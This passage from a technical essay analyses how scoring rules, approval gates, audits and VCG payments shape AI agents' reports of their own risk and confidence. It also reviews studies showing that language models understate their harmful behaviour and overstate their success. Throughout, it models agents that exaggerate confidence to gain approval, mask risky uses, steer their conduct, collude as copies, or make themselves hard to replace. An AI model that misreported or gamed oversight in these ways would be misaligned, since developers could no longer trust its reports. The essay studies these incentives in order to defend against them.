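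The probability of approval can rise gradually with the report. In the example with the 0.8 threshold, it can rise in a straight line from zero at a report of 0.7 to one at 0.8. A flatter gate leads to wrong decisions on some tasks, but the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall in slope, so it is small if the gate is only slightly too flat.

Lovén and Tarkoma also prove that some distortion is unavoidable. Under the Brier score, a straight-line gate over the whole scale, such as approving each request with a probability equal to the reported confidence, raises nearly every report by the same amount, which the developer could subtract. But such a gate would often approve bad tasks and refuse good ones. When perfect screening is possible, the best gate for the developer is never a straight line and so gives the agent a reason to misreport.

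This remedy fails when the threshold would have to exceed 1.0. If the developer's real standard is 0.8 and approval is worth 0.04, the threshold has to be exactly 1.0. If approval is worth more, some agents below the standard will claim certainty whatever the threshold. The developer can then approve only a fraction of the claims of certainty. If approval is worth 0.1, approving 40% of them restores the dividing line at 0.8, but 60% of the good tasks still go to review. Under the logarithmic score, a suitable threshold always exists because a false claim of certainty carries an infinite expected penalty, but a developer that can withhold only a limited reward can't impose such a penalty.

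The developer also has to know what approval is worth to the agent, and that value has to be the same for every task. If the developer wants to approve only tasks with at least a 0.6 probability of success, but assumes approval is worth 0.01 when it is actually worth 0.04, it will set the threshold for the reported probability at 0.7 and approve tasks whose actual probability is as low as 0.5. Lovén and Tarkoma note that these quantities come from the agent's training and that the developer may have only an estimate of them. Their model covers a single decision with two possible outcomes.

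Even with the right threshold, the reports remain false. Suppose the true success probabilities of approved tasks are spread evenly between 0.6 and 1. Their average risk is then 20%, but the average reported risk is 15%. A developer that also used these reports to plan its recovery team would prepare for too little harm.

### Forecasts that choose between actions

A related problem arises when the developer asks for a forecast of each possible action's outcome and takes the most promising action. The developer then sees only that action's outcome, so it can't score the other forecasts.

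Suppose a coding agent believes that a rewrite has a 60% chance of working and a quick patch only a 5% chance. If it says so, the developer chooses the rewrite, and the agent's expected Brier penalty is 0.24. If the agent instead gives the rewrite no chance, the developer chooses the patch and never tests that false forecast. The agent is then scored only on its forecast for the patch, which will almost certainly fail as predicted, so the expected penalty is about 0.05.

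Lovén and colleagues credit Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm with proving in 2010 that no combination of scoring rule and decision rule is strictly proper in this setting. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that decision rules such as "always take the action with the best forecast" can give forecasters an incentive to misreport under any scoring rule.

Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and co-authors showed that the decision maker can fix this by giving every action some chance and dividing the score by the probability of the action it took. Suppose the developer takes the action with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other action 5% of the time. It multiplies the penalty by about 1.05 when it takes the first action and by 20 when it takes the second. Each forecast then counts exactly once on average, whichever one is better. The honest agent's expected penalty is 0.24 + 0.05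 = 0.29, and lying about the rewrite raises it to about 0.65.

The drawback is that the developer must sometimes take an action it expects to be worse. It can do so less often, but the multiplier then grows, reaching 100 when the chance is 1%. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests asking instead for forecasts of a proxy, which is related to the outcome and can be observed whichever action the decision maker takes. The decision maker can then score every forecast and still choose the best action each time. For a coding agent, the proxy might be how each version performs in an automated test, if it is safe to run both versions there.

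Randomizing approval doesn't remove the agent's incentive to exaggerate, because the agent has a stake in the decision itself. Lovén and colleagues assume that the developer scores every report, whether or not it approves the request, so missing outcomes don't cause the problem. Suppose the developer approves 95% of requests that meet a confidence threshold of 0.8 and 5% of the rest. Meeting the threshold raises the chance of approval by 90 percentage points, so an agent with a true confidence of 0.6 will exaggerate if approval is worth more than about 0.044, compared with 0.04 without randomization. The incentive disappears only if approval doesn't depend on the report.

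### Commitment and separate roles

Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies, and role separation seems much the more useful.

Under Lovén and Tarkoma's commitment remedy, the developer fixes in advance which actions the agent may take in each situation. The agent acts alone if an action is permitted and its true probability of success clears the threshold. Otherwise, the agent hands the task to a competent delegate, such as a human reviewer. The agent is then helpful and honest, and gives up only some autonomy. However, they assume that a verifier blocks or cancels any departure from this policy, including a false report. A verifier that could recognize a false confidence report would already know most of what the developer wants to learn. A promise by the agent wouldn't help either, because Lovén and Tarkoma show that an agent choosing a reporting policy in advance would choose the same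 exaggerated one.

The list of permitted actions is useful even without such a verifier, as long as it depends on things the developer can check. A rule that every change to password-handling code needs review works regardless of the confidence the agent reports, though it will send some safe changes to review. The delegate also has to be competent, because handing tasks over achieves little if overworked reviewers approve whatever they receive.

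Role separation assigns the choice of action to an actor and the job of reporting its probability of success to a critic. Training rewards the critic only for accuracy. Because the critic gains nothing from approval, it does best by reporting honestly, without any enforcement. The developer refuses requests whose reported probability of success is below the threshold, and can send those tasks to a reviewer.

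The critic has to know what the actor knows about the actor's chances of success, and small errors in its estimates can have a larger effect on decisions than on its average score. Suppose true success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the critic is always off by 0.05, equally often in either direction. Its average Brier penalty rises by only 0.0025, but it puts 5% of tasks on the wrong side of the threshold. A developer choosing between critics should therefore compare their errors near the threshold as well as their average scores.

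The separation between actor and critic can also be incomplete. If the actor is rewarded for approval, it has an incentive to choose actions that the critic overrates or to present its work misleadingly. If one model plays both roles, training it to win approval as an actor may also affect its answers as a critic. The paper's proof avoids these problems by assuming that the actor always chooses the best action and that the critic has the same information as the actor.

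### What a VCG payment adds

VCG payments avoid the distortion by charging the agent for the losses its approval imposes on everyone else. A gate charges nothing for approval, so the coding agent gains 0.3 when its reported risk falls to the threshold. Under the payment rule, if the agent bears the harm, its charge rises at that point from 1.0 for a reserved reviewer to 1.3 for expected late calls. An agent with a true risk of exactly 32.5% saves 0.3 in delay and pays 0.3 more, so it is indifferent between the two plans.

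A charge can also restore honesty by canceling the agent's stake in the decision. The approach builds on a model in Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), in which an expert earns a score but also cares about the decision. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that, in their setting, every payment rule that makes honesty optimal is a proper score minus a charge equal to the value of approval. For the coding agent, the developer could charge 0.3 for skipping the reservation, which would leave the agent indifferent between the plans. Adding even a small Brier penalty would then make the truth strictly best.

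The VCG rule has the same structure. If the agent bears the harm and pays the developer's actual costs, it gets 3.7 with a reservation and 5 − 4p without one when it reports its cases honestly, where p is now its true risk. The developer's choice between the two plans works as a proper score for the reported risk, because the agent does best when the developer chooses correctly. The score isn't strictly proper, since many reports lead to the same plan.

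A scoring rule needs only a record of what happened. VCG payments require an agent that bears the harm or faces audits, a currency that the agent values and the developer can collect, and an estimate in that currency of what each decision costs everyone else. Canceling the stake requires the developer to know what approval is worth to the agent. If the delay costs the agent 0.35 but the developer charges 0.3, a stake of 0.05 remains. With a Brier weight of 5, agents within ten percentage points of the threshold will still lie.

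Lovén and Tarkoma argue that a developer can't charge an AI agent in this way if the agent has no budget and its training has already fixed its rewards. A developer that trains its own agent can remove the reward for approval if that is where the stake comes from. A stake that nobody set deliberately is harder to cancel. For example, training may favor agents that finish more tasks because they never wait for a reviewer.

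## When the reporter's own behaviour produces the cases

An agent that has reported a risk of 10% can make its report accurate by changing how it works. It can take more care or turn down harder tasks if its risk would otherwise be 40%, or add some risky changes if it would otherwise be 2%. Steering means changing one's behaviour so that the record matches the risk distribution already reported. Satchidanandan and Dahleh's theorem assumes that nature draws every case type, so steering cannot occur in their model. But an AI system's own choices largely determine whether its uses are risky, so the developer's rewards can change the risk itself as well as the reports about it.

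### Knowing, masking and steering

Economists distinguish hidden information, which a participant knows and the planner doesn't, from hidden action, which a participant takes unobserved. A car insurer faces both. Drivers know more than the insurer about how well they drive, and they may drive less carefully once they have insurance. Roger Myerson's general model of 1982 includes both problems. Both also arise when someone deploys an agent that decides how carefully to work and then reports on the results.

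Suppose an agent claims a risk of 10% and then reports 10% of its uses as risky. It may have known its risk, masked the rest of its risky uses, or steered its behaviour to match the claim. It passes the frequency test in all three cases, but other evidence can distinguish them. In the table, the agent that masks or steers would normally have a risk of 40%.

| What the agent did | Uses it reports as risky | Uses that are really risky | Risk of a copy that never saw the claim |
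|---|---|---|---|
| Knew its risk | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Masked | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Steered | 10% | 10% | 40% |

A third of the masking agent's "safe" reports are false, so an auditor who recognizes risky uses and checks ten of those reports will find at least one masked case 98% of the time.

Audits can't expose steering, because the steering agent's reports are true. The developer has to compare the agent with a copy that does the same kind of work but has never stated or seen the figure. If each is used 100 times and their rates are 10% and 40%, the difference is more than five standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The developer can also put different figures in the instructions of different copies. If the copies' actual risks follow the figures, the figures are influencing behavior.

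The comparison has limits. Training a model to predict itself may change how every copy behaves, in which case the developer needs a version from before that training. An agent may also have foreseen its own steering. If it expected to work more carefully after claiming 10%, its claim was an honest forecast that helped to make itself true. Steering from 40% down to 10% by taking more care is an improvement, so the developer may not mind it. Steering up from 2% is harmful, and steering down by refusing useful work may be harmful too.

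### Accuracy rewards predictability

An agent that gains only from accurate forecasts has a reason to be predictable, but not necessarily safe. If the true risk is q and the agent reports it honestly, its expected Brier penalty is q(1 − q). This penalty is 0.24 at a risk of 40%, 0.09 at either 10% or 90%, and zero if the agent's uses are never risky or always risky.

Whether the agent makes every use safe or every use risky depends on which is easier. Suppose the extra effort of eliminating risk would reduce the coding agent's payoff by 0.3 per use, while making every use risky would reduce it by only 0.05, because the agent just has to touch the password code each time. With a Brier weight of 1, either change reduces the Brier penalty by 0.24. The agent therefore gains 0.19 by making every use risky and would lose 0.06 by making every use safe.

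The developer can correct this by adding a fixed penalty for each risky use. The penalty doesn't depend on the forecast, so the scoring rule remains strictly proper. With a penalty of 1, the agent's expected loss is q(1 − q) + q, which rises as q goes from 0 to 1. In the example, the agent now loses 0.64 if it changes nothing, 1.05 if it makes every use risky and 0.3 if it makes every use safe. Someone other than the agent has to count the risky uses, or the agent will hide them.

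Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, studied this problem in prediction markets, where a trader might profit by forecasting an act of sabotage and then carrying it out. They describe all the proper scoring rules that never give a forecaster a reason to harm the person asking for the forecast. They also show that with n forecasters, this protection raises the worst-case cost by a factor on the order of n. That matters less to a developer whose rewards are numbers in a training process rather than money.

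### Paying the agent to choose the right risk

VCG payments don't have this defect. An agent that bears all the costs, including the harm, also chooses its own risk efficiently.

The coding agent gets 3.7 per use if it has a risk of 40% and reports it honestly. If it cuts the risk to 10%, it gets 4.6, because the developer no longer reserves a reviewer and expects late calls to cost 0.4 per use. The agent will therefore cut the risk exactly when the effort costs less than 0.9 per use. This is also the total saving for everyone, since the cost of review and delay falls from 1.3 to 0.4.

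The agent also chooses the right amount of effort. Suppose that cutting the risk by x costs 10x². Cutting it from 40% to 20% then costs 0.4 in effort, and late calls cost another 0.8, for a total of 1.2. This is the lowest possible total, and the agent's own payoff is highest at the same level of risk.

Matsushima and Noda (2020), in *Mechanism Design with General Ex-Ante Investments*, compare such payments to selling a firm to its manager for a fixed price. The manager keeps every gain and bears every loss, so the manager's best decisions are also best for the firm. Matsushima and Noda credit Rogerson (1992), in *Contractual Solutions to the Hold-Up Problem*, with proving that such payments lead participants to invest efficiently before their private information arrives, if values are private and each participant's investment affects only its own case types.

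The same reasoning applies to an agent's effort to learn about itself. In *Information Acquisition and Efficient Mechanism Design*, Bergemann and Välimäki (2002) proved that with private values, a VCG mechanism gives participants the right incentive to gather information before they report. Suppose the coding agent's risk is equally likely to be 10% or 55%, and the agent doesn't yet know which. If it reports its best estimate, 32.5%, its payoff is 3.7. If it finds out first, its payoff is 4.6 when the risk is 10% and 3.7 when it is 55%, or 4.15 on average. It is therefore willing to spend up to 0.45 per use on testing itself, which equals the information's total value to all participants.

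The frequency test can discourage an agent from reducing its risk, however. Suppose the agent truthfully claims 40% and later discovers an easy way to cut its risk to 10%. If it does so and reports honestly, its record leaves the permitted window after about 23 uses and the fines begin. It can avoid them only by staying risky or by reporting safe uses as risky. A developer with a single agent can drop the test and charge for actual costs instead, but it should still invite a new forecast, or it will keep paying for reviewers it no longer needs.

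### Agents that can affect each other

The usual VCG charge includes W*(others), the welfare the developer could reach without the agent being charged. This is a problem when one agent can change another's risk, which is easy to do if both work on the same software.

Suppose agent A leaves its code undocumented. Each use of the code then produces 1 less unit of welfare if agent B works alone, but only 0.2 less if the developer can ask A to explain it. A's payoff is the total welfare minus W*(others), the welfare B could produce alone. The total falls by 0.2 and the deduction falls by 1, so A gains 0.8 per use by making itself harder to replace. Matsushima and Noda show that this incentive is typical of payment rules with such a deduction. They propose replacing W*(others) with a fixed fee, so that A would lose 0.2 per use instead.

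The fixed fee can leave the planner with a deficit if participants must never end up worse off than if they had stayed out. With a single agent, W*(others) is zero, so this problem doesn't arise.

Matsushima and Noda also prove that each independent way a participant can change the case types removes one degree of freedom in designing its payments. The coding agent has two case types, so apart from the decision itself, a payment rule consists of one amount for a risky use and one for a safe use. Inducing the right effort fixes the gap between these amounts, so the developer can choose only a flat amount to add to both. If honest reporting requires a different gap, no payment rule of this form can produce both honest reporting and the right effort.

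### Effort when users bear the harm

When users bear the harm and nobody audits the reports, the agent can keep 5.0 per use whatever its true risk is. It therefore has no reason to spend even 0.01 per use on safety, and it will take any dangerous shortcut that saves 0.01.

Audits restore the incentive to work carefully if the expected fine for a masked case is at least 4, the level that keeps the agent honest at any risk. The agent then gains 0.9 again by going from 40% to 10%. A smaller fine can fail. An expected fine of 3.25 is just enough to keep the agent honest at a risk of 40%. But if the agent can cut its risk to 10%, it gets 4.6 there by reporting honestly and 4.675 by masking everything, so it may become safer and start lying at the same time. A developer will miss this if it checks the incentive to work carefully and the incentive to report honestly separately.

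The very small charges that secure honest reports with 2% audits have a different weakness. They give the agent little incentive to reduce the risk. The agent reports honestly whether the risk is 40% or 10%, but it gets 4.974 in the first case and 4.992 in the second. It will therefore spend no more than 0.018 per use to lower the risk from 40% to 10%, although that improvement is worth 0.9 to everyone together.

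These examples rely on audits, which bring in outside evidence about each case. Without such evidence, the general results are negative. Bergemann and Välimäki find that when one participant's information affects another's values, a mechanism can't in general ensure both the right preparation and the right decision afterwards. Matsushima and Noda reach a similar conclusion for hidden actions, although they note that payments like Mezzetti's can make efficiency possible again.

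### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also affect the outcome without deliberate steering, an effect researchers call performative prediction. A developer that reads a high risk figure may give the agent easier tasks, and an agent that finds the figure in its instructions may change its behaviour in response.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a report's influence on the outcome with a function f, where f(p) is the true probability after the forecaster reports p. A report p is a fixed point if f(p) = p, meaning it is still accurate after it has had its effect. The paper treats fixed points as the standard of honesty, because a developer can base plans on such a report.

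A strictly proper scoring rule doesn't generally lead the forecaster to a fixed point. Suppose the coding agent's report moves its risk a fifth of the way toward the reported figure. If its risk would otherwise be 40%, a report of p results in a risk of 0.32 + 0.2p, and the only fixed point is 40%. But the best report under the Brier score is about 36.7%, which results in a risk of 39.3%. The agent gives up a little accuracy to make the outcome slightly more predictable. At a fixed point, some misreporting of this kind always improves the expected score unless the risk is 0%, 50% or 100%, because, as with an approval gate, a small enough misreport reduces accuracy very little.

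The distortion is worse for low risks. If the agent's risk would otherwise be 10%, its best report is 0%, and the actual risk is then 8%.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule has this problem for some f, even when f has only one fixed point. For smooth, randomly drawn influences, the best report is almost never a fixed point, except possibly at the ends of the scale.

There may also be several fixed points. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Honest forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected Brier penalty, 0.09, so the score does not favour a sound bank over a failing one. The report with the lowest expected penalty is that a run is certain, which raises the probability of a run to 94.6% and has an expected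 penalty of only 0.054.

### How far off the reports can be

With two outcomes and the Brier score, the gap between the reported and the actual probability is at most half of the forecast's influence. If a report pulls the actual probability a fifth of the way toward itself, the error is at most 10 percentage points. In simulations, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the worst-case error reaches this bound for influences of up to one half. For stronger influences, the worst-case error shrinks, because nearly any report is accurate when the actual probability follows the report almost completely.

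When there are only two outcomes, other scoring rules can make the error as small as the developer likes, but accuracy then matters far more at some probabilities than at others. Suppose a report moves the outcome's probability one for one, and the developer wants an error of at most 0.01 on the paper's measure of distance. Under the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues construct, accuracy matters about 130,000 times as much near a probability of two thirds as near one half. A model trained on such a rule might learn very little about probabilities near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the importance of accuracy varies exponentially under every rule with this kind of guarantee.

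With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. A developer who asks for the probabilities of "safe", "security flaw" and "data loss" already has three outcomes. When the influence is small, the smallest error any rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to it.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, using the Brier score and 948 randomly generated influences. Combining the errors on all five outcomes, the best report was on average 0.10 from the true distribution and 0.15 from the fixed point. The error correlated only moderately with the strength of the influence (0.31) and depended more on the location of the fixed point. Sizable errors are therefore possible, but the random influences don't represent any real system, so the simulation can't be used to estimate how large the errors would be for a language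 model.

A different way of training avoids the incentive by giving the agent no credit for influencing the outcome. The developer records what happened after the last forecast, treats that record as given, and trains the next forecast to match it. In the coding example, an agent that starts by reporting 0% would then report 32%, 38.4% and 39.7%, moving toward the fixed point of 40%. Such training leads to an honest forecast but not necessarily a good one. In the bank example, a first forecast of 55% leads to 10%, and one of 65% leads to 90%.

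Ordinary training on past data works in roughly this way, so it isn't obvious that a language model would learn to exploit its influence. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways it might. The model may search over possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Developers or customers may keep whichever models score best. A model trained only on historical data may generalize badly once it knows that its forecasts affect outcomes. Developers may also adopt a training method that doesn't use gradients.

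### Auditing the forecast

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a similar model. The forecaster's expected audit penalty grows with the distance between the report and the probability that would have held without any forecast.

With a strictly proper rule, no audit penalty makes the agent fully honest unless the risk is exactly 0%, 50% or 100%. But larger penalties shrink the error. In the example with a 40% risk, the agent understates the risk by 3.3 percentage points without audits, and by only 0.2 points when the expected audit penalty is ten times the squared error.

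Chan's own solution is to pay the forecaster a fixed amount, regardless of accuracy, and penalize it if it fails an audit. Because it can gain only by avoiding the penalty, it reports the truth. For a human expert, this would mean a salary and the threat of an investigation. Chan concedes that it is unclear how to penalize an algorithm in this way, and that the model assumes auditors can somehow recognize a report that is far from the truth.

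For an AI system, the developer could estimate the missing probability from copies that never see the forecast, then score the forecast against those copies' behaviour, which the forecast can't affect. This removes the incentive for the system to steer its behaviour after the report, but it still has an incentive to be predictable in general, since training that rewards accuracy can make every copy more predictable at once.

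Such a score also rewards a forecast of what would have happened without the forecast, which may not be what the developer needs. One of Chan's models covers cases such as an election where a near-certain prediction keeps the favorite's supporters at home. If the favorite would otherwise have a 90% chance of winning, publishing a forecast of 90% reduces that chance to about 64%. A developer reserving reviewers wants to know the risk after the forecast has had its effect.

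### Setting two forecasters against each other

Hudson proposes rewarding forecasters only for being more accurate than each other. With two forecasters, each one's score is its own accuracy minus the other's, so the scores always add up to zero. If both are equally accurate, both get zero however predictable the outcome was, because making the world more predictable helps the other forecaster just as much.

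Hudson applies this to forecasts that determine which action the developer takes. In the earlier example, the developer chooses between a rewrite with a 60% chance of working and a quick patch with a 5% chance, and a single forecaster gains by claiming that the rewrite has no chance.

With two forecasters, the developer chooses the action with the most favorable forecast from either one. If forecaster A says that the rewrite has no chance and forecaster B gives the true chance of 60%, the developer chooses the rewrite. A's expected penalty is 0.6 and B's is 0.24, so A's expected score, which is B's penalty minus its own, is −0.36. If both say that the rewrite has no chance, either can gain 0.36 by switching to the truth. Exaggeration also fails. If both claim that the patch has a 90% chance, either can gain about 0.72 by switching to the true 5%, because the other's claim still gets the patch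 chosen.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the developer takes the action it would most prefer if it knew the facts, and that both forecasters are honest about that action. They have no incentive to lie about the other actions, but their incentive to be honest about them is weak. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only these zero-sum rules achieve this. Hudson concludes that the right incentives are very unlikely to arise by accident.

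The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. Hudson tested the idea in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training deliberately rewarded models for influencing the decision. Models trained without competition became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate overall, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. Zero-sum training avoided these problems. It also stopped models that had already learned to influence the decision from doing so, and it worked faster when the two forecasts came from slightly different versions of the same model.

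*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) extends the approach to the choice of categories. Someone who asks only whether a software update will fail may miss that its failures would be much worse than those of the existing system. In the paper's example, a manager deploys the update when minor and major failures are combined into one category, but keeps the old software when they are listed separately.

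Their remedy is to add a second expert. The first expert proposes a set of categories and earns more if the set is simpler. The second may then split the categories further, and wins a bonus at the first expert's expense if the split changes the decision. In equilibrium, the first expert proposes the simplest set of categories for which no further split would change the decision. This could help a developer decide which case types a risk distribution should contain, since a single "risky" category may combine flaws that need quite different amounts of review.

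In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 5 for tests that would help a weaker judge model choose between two programs. A plain request produced nearly 14 tests on average. Prompts that told the model to act as if it were maximizing its score under the mechanism led to fewer tests and better decisions than the ordinary prompts. The researchers then trained eight open models on the mechanism's rewards. Six learned to propose fewer tests, and only one of the eight became significantly less useful to the judge.

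### When both forecasters are copies of the agent

Hudson and colleagues used the same model for all the experts in their experiments, and argue that a model without memory can act as both experts without creating incentives to collude. That seems reasonable for experts who care only about their scores, although the experiments don't test for collusion directly. The argument is much less reassuring if the experts are copies of the system whose behavior they forecast.

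Identical copies with identical information may always give the same answer, in which case both score zero whether they are right or wrong. The equilibrium argument assumes that one forecaster can tell the truth while the other lies, but a model that expects its copy to give the same answer has nothing to gain from switching to the truth. During training, the developer can avoid this by holding the copy's forecast fixed while updating the model, as Hudson did. The update then works much like ordinary training on past data. After training, the competition between the copies adds nothing to whatever honesty the model has learned.

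A related problem is that both copies may underestimate the same risk. Neither would then lose to the other, so the developer should also look at each copy's ordinary Brier score.

An acting model may also care about the decision itself. Suppose the coding agent's risk is 40%, and two copies forecast it under a joint Brier score with a weight of 30. Under the optimistic rule, the developer skips the reservation if either copy claims 32.5% or less. If one copy claims 32.5% and the other tells the truth, the lying copy loses about 0.17 in score. But if it values avoiding the delay at 0.3, it still gains overall, and the honest copy can't stop it. Believing the more pessimistic forecast doesn't prevent this, because both copies can claim 32.5%. Neither then has a reason to switch to the truth, since it would gain about 0.17 in score and lose 0.3 to the delay.

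Finally, an acting model could help one forecaster win. Suppose forecaster A claims a 10% risk, forecaster B claims the usual 40%, and the acting model shares in A's reward. If the model acts so that the risk is 10%, A's expected Brier penalty is 0.09 and B's is 0.18, so A wins by 0.09. If A had claimed 90% and the model had made the risk 90%, A would win by 0.25. Hudson's proof doesn't cover this case, because it takes the probabilities for each action as given. Joint scoring therefore removes the reward for predictability only if the acting model doesn't share in either forecaster's score. This is another reason to train the acting model and the forecasters separately.

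## Whether a language model knows its own risk distribution

The payment rule assumes that the reporter knows its own risk distribution, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that language models know little about theirs. When researchers ask a model how often it would do something harmful, its answer is usually too low and matches other models' behavior about as well as its own. A developer can usually get a better forecast by measuring the behavior of the model or of similar models.

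### Comparing predictions with behavior

The broadest test is *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), which measured how often language models showed particular behaviors in nine evaluations and compared those rates with the models' own predictions. It tested twelve models, counting three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) twice each, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

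One evaluation measures accuracy on exam questions. Most of the others cover behavior a developer might worry about, such as dropping a correct answer when the user objects, lying under pressure, misusing tools, breaking an airline's rules while acting as its customer service agent, and blackmailing someone at a simulated company.

Each evaluation has several conditions. In the evaluation where the user objects to a correct answer, the conditions are academic subjects, and the model predicts how often it will give in on questions from each subject. The main score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates. It is 1 when the predictions track the measurements perfectly, and 0 when the two are unrelated or the model predicts the same rate for every condition.

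Even a model that knew its own rates perfectly wouldn't score 1, because the measured rates are noisy. If a model can answer 70% of the questions in a subject, its result on a sample of 20 will typically be off by about ten percentage points. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated the score a perfect predictor would get for each model on each evaluation, which they call the noise ceiling, and dropped the combinations where noise outweighed real differences. They also fixed their methods and wrote down thirteen expected results before scoring the final test data. Nine held, one held partly and three failed.

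| Source of the prediction | Correlation with measured behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, with its measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The model's answer about itself, with the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, with the exact test items | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the exact test items, averaged | 0.35 |
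| Other models' measured behavior, averaged | 0.53 |

Even when a model was given the exact items, its predictions about itself typically reached only 27% of the noise ceiling. Predictions based on the average behavior of other models reached 69%, without asking the model any questions.

### Changing who the question is about

A correlation of 0.24 could still reflect some self-knowledge. But a model that privately knew its own tendencies should do worse when asked about AI agents in general, and the models did no worse. The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior better than its own answers did, though averaging also removes some noise. In a stricter comparison, Blandfort and Pawar scored each model's answers against every model's measured behavior. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behavior and at 0.25 with other models' behavior.

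A record of past behavior helps, but a model has no special skill at interpreting its own record. Given the same record, a separate analyst model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 0.28, while the model itself scored 0.19.

Self-knowledge can add little on some evaluations. Models find the same exam subjects hard, so only about 4% of the reliable variation in accuracy is specific to one model. For breaking the airline's rules, the figure is about 97%. Self-knowledge would be most valuable there, because other models' behavior doesn't help predict a given model's (the correlation is −0.09). Yet the models' predictions about themselves reached a correlation of only 0.11, even when given the exact items. This is a weak test, because each model has only seven conditions and the items show only the start of a long conversation.

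After controlling for other models' behavior, Blandfort and Pawar still found a small correlation (0.12) between a model's predictions from the exact test items and its actual behavior, mostly because of the evaluations on demographic bias and giving in to users. This may be self-knowledge, or it may be information in the test items that isn't reflected in the other models' behavior.

### How far the reports understate harm

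A developer deciding how many reviewers to reserve needs to know the overall level of risk, which a correlation doesn't measure. If a model understated every rate by 20 percentage points, the correlation between its stated rates and the actual rates could still be 1.

The risks the models reported from a description alone were too low by 19 percentage points on average, and by 42 points for tool misuse. If the coding agent understated its 40% risk by 19 points, it would report 21% and the developer would skip the reservation. The total cost of review and delay would then rise from 1.3 to 1.6 per use, even if the agent honestly reported every risky use.

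Much of this understatement depends on whether the question is about the model itself or AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models gave figures 15 points lower for themselves than for agents in general. When they had the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves higher than agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the results they predicted in advance.

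Asking models about themselves and asking them about agents in general seem to produce different kinds of answers. When asked what they would do, models tend to state a policy, such as "I would not", and give a rate of zero. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of the answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% of the answers about agents in general. Describing the misbehavior more fully can make a model deny it more strongly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would exploit an exam's points system 75% of the time, but its prediction fell to 0% once the description made clear that this meant picking a wrong answer for points.

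Frontier models weren't clearly better than small ones at predicting their own behavior. On the four evaluations that allow a comparison, the correlation between self-reports from a description and actual behavior was only 0.02 higher for frontier models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible. With the exact items, the correlation was 0.36 for frontier models and 0.32 for smaller ones, but the frontier models' answers fit the smaller models' behavior about as well as their own. Frontier models therefore seem to understand AI systems in general somewhat better.

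### Forecasts of success

Models also overestimate their chances of completing a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, although most were somewhat better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

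In a second experiment, each model received a series of nine contracts, each for one task, that it could accept or decline. If it accepted, it earned a dollar for solving the task and lost a dollar for failing. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn about nothing on average, while one that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would earn about 50 cents per contract offered.

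The models could see how their earlier attempts had turned out, but all of them remained overconfident. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and earned about nothing. GPT-4.5 and the Claude Sonnet models learned to decline more contracts, and their profits rose. Every model's decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities it stated, so the losses came mainly from overconfidence in those probabilities.

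Working on a task doesn't reliably correct a model's estimate either. In a third experiment, ten models updated their forecasts after every step of longer programming tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned step by step did no better than the others.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 harder tasks, which are closer to the coding agent's work and typically require changes to several files. A separate copy of each model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after seeing the finished patch.

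| Model | Actual success | Forecast before starting | Estimate after seeing the patch | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

A failed patch isn't necessarily dangerous, so these aren't forecasts of risk in the sense of the coding example. The gaps will also shrink as agents get better at the tasks, even if their forecasts don't improve. An agent that always predicts 77% will be right on average once it succeeds on 77% of its tasks.

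In the estimates they made after the work, the models could barely tell their good patches from their bad ones. This is a different problem, because Satchidanandan and Dahleh's rule assumes that the reporter observes the type of each case. For a random pair of one successful and one failed patch, Gemini gave the successful one the higher estimate about 51% of the time, counting ties as half. Claude did so 55% of the time and GPT 58%, while guessing would give 50%. An agent with this little insight may report a risky use as safe without intending to mask it.

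### Evidence of self-knowledge

Some experiments give a more favorable picture. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either wrong answers to trivia questions or insecure code, since earlier work had shown that such narrow training can make a model harmful in general. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect.

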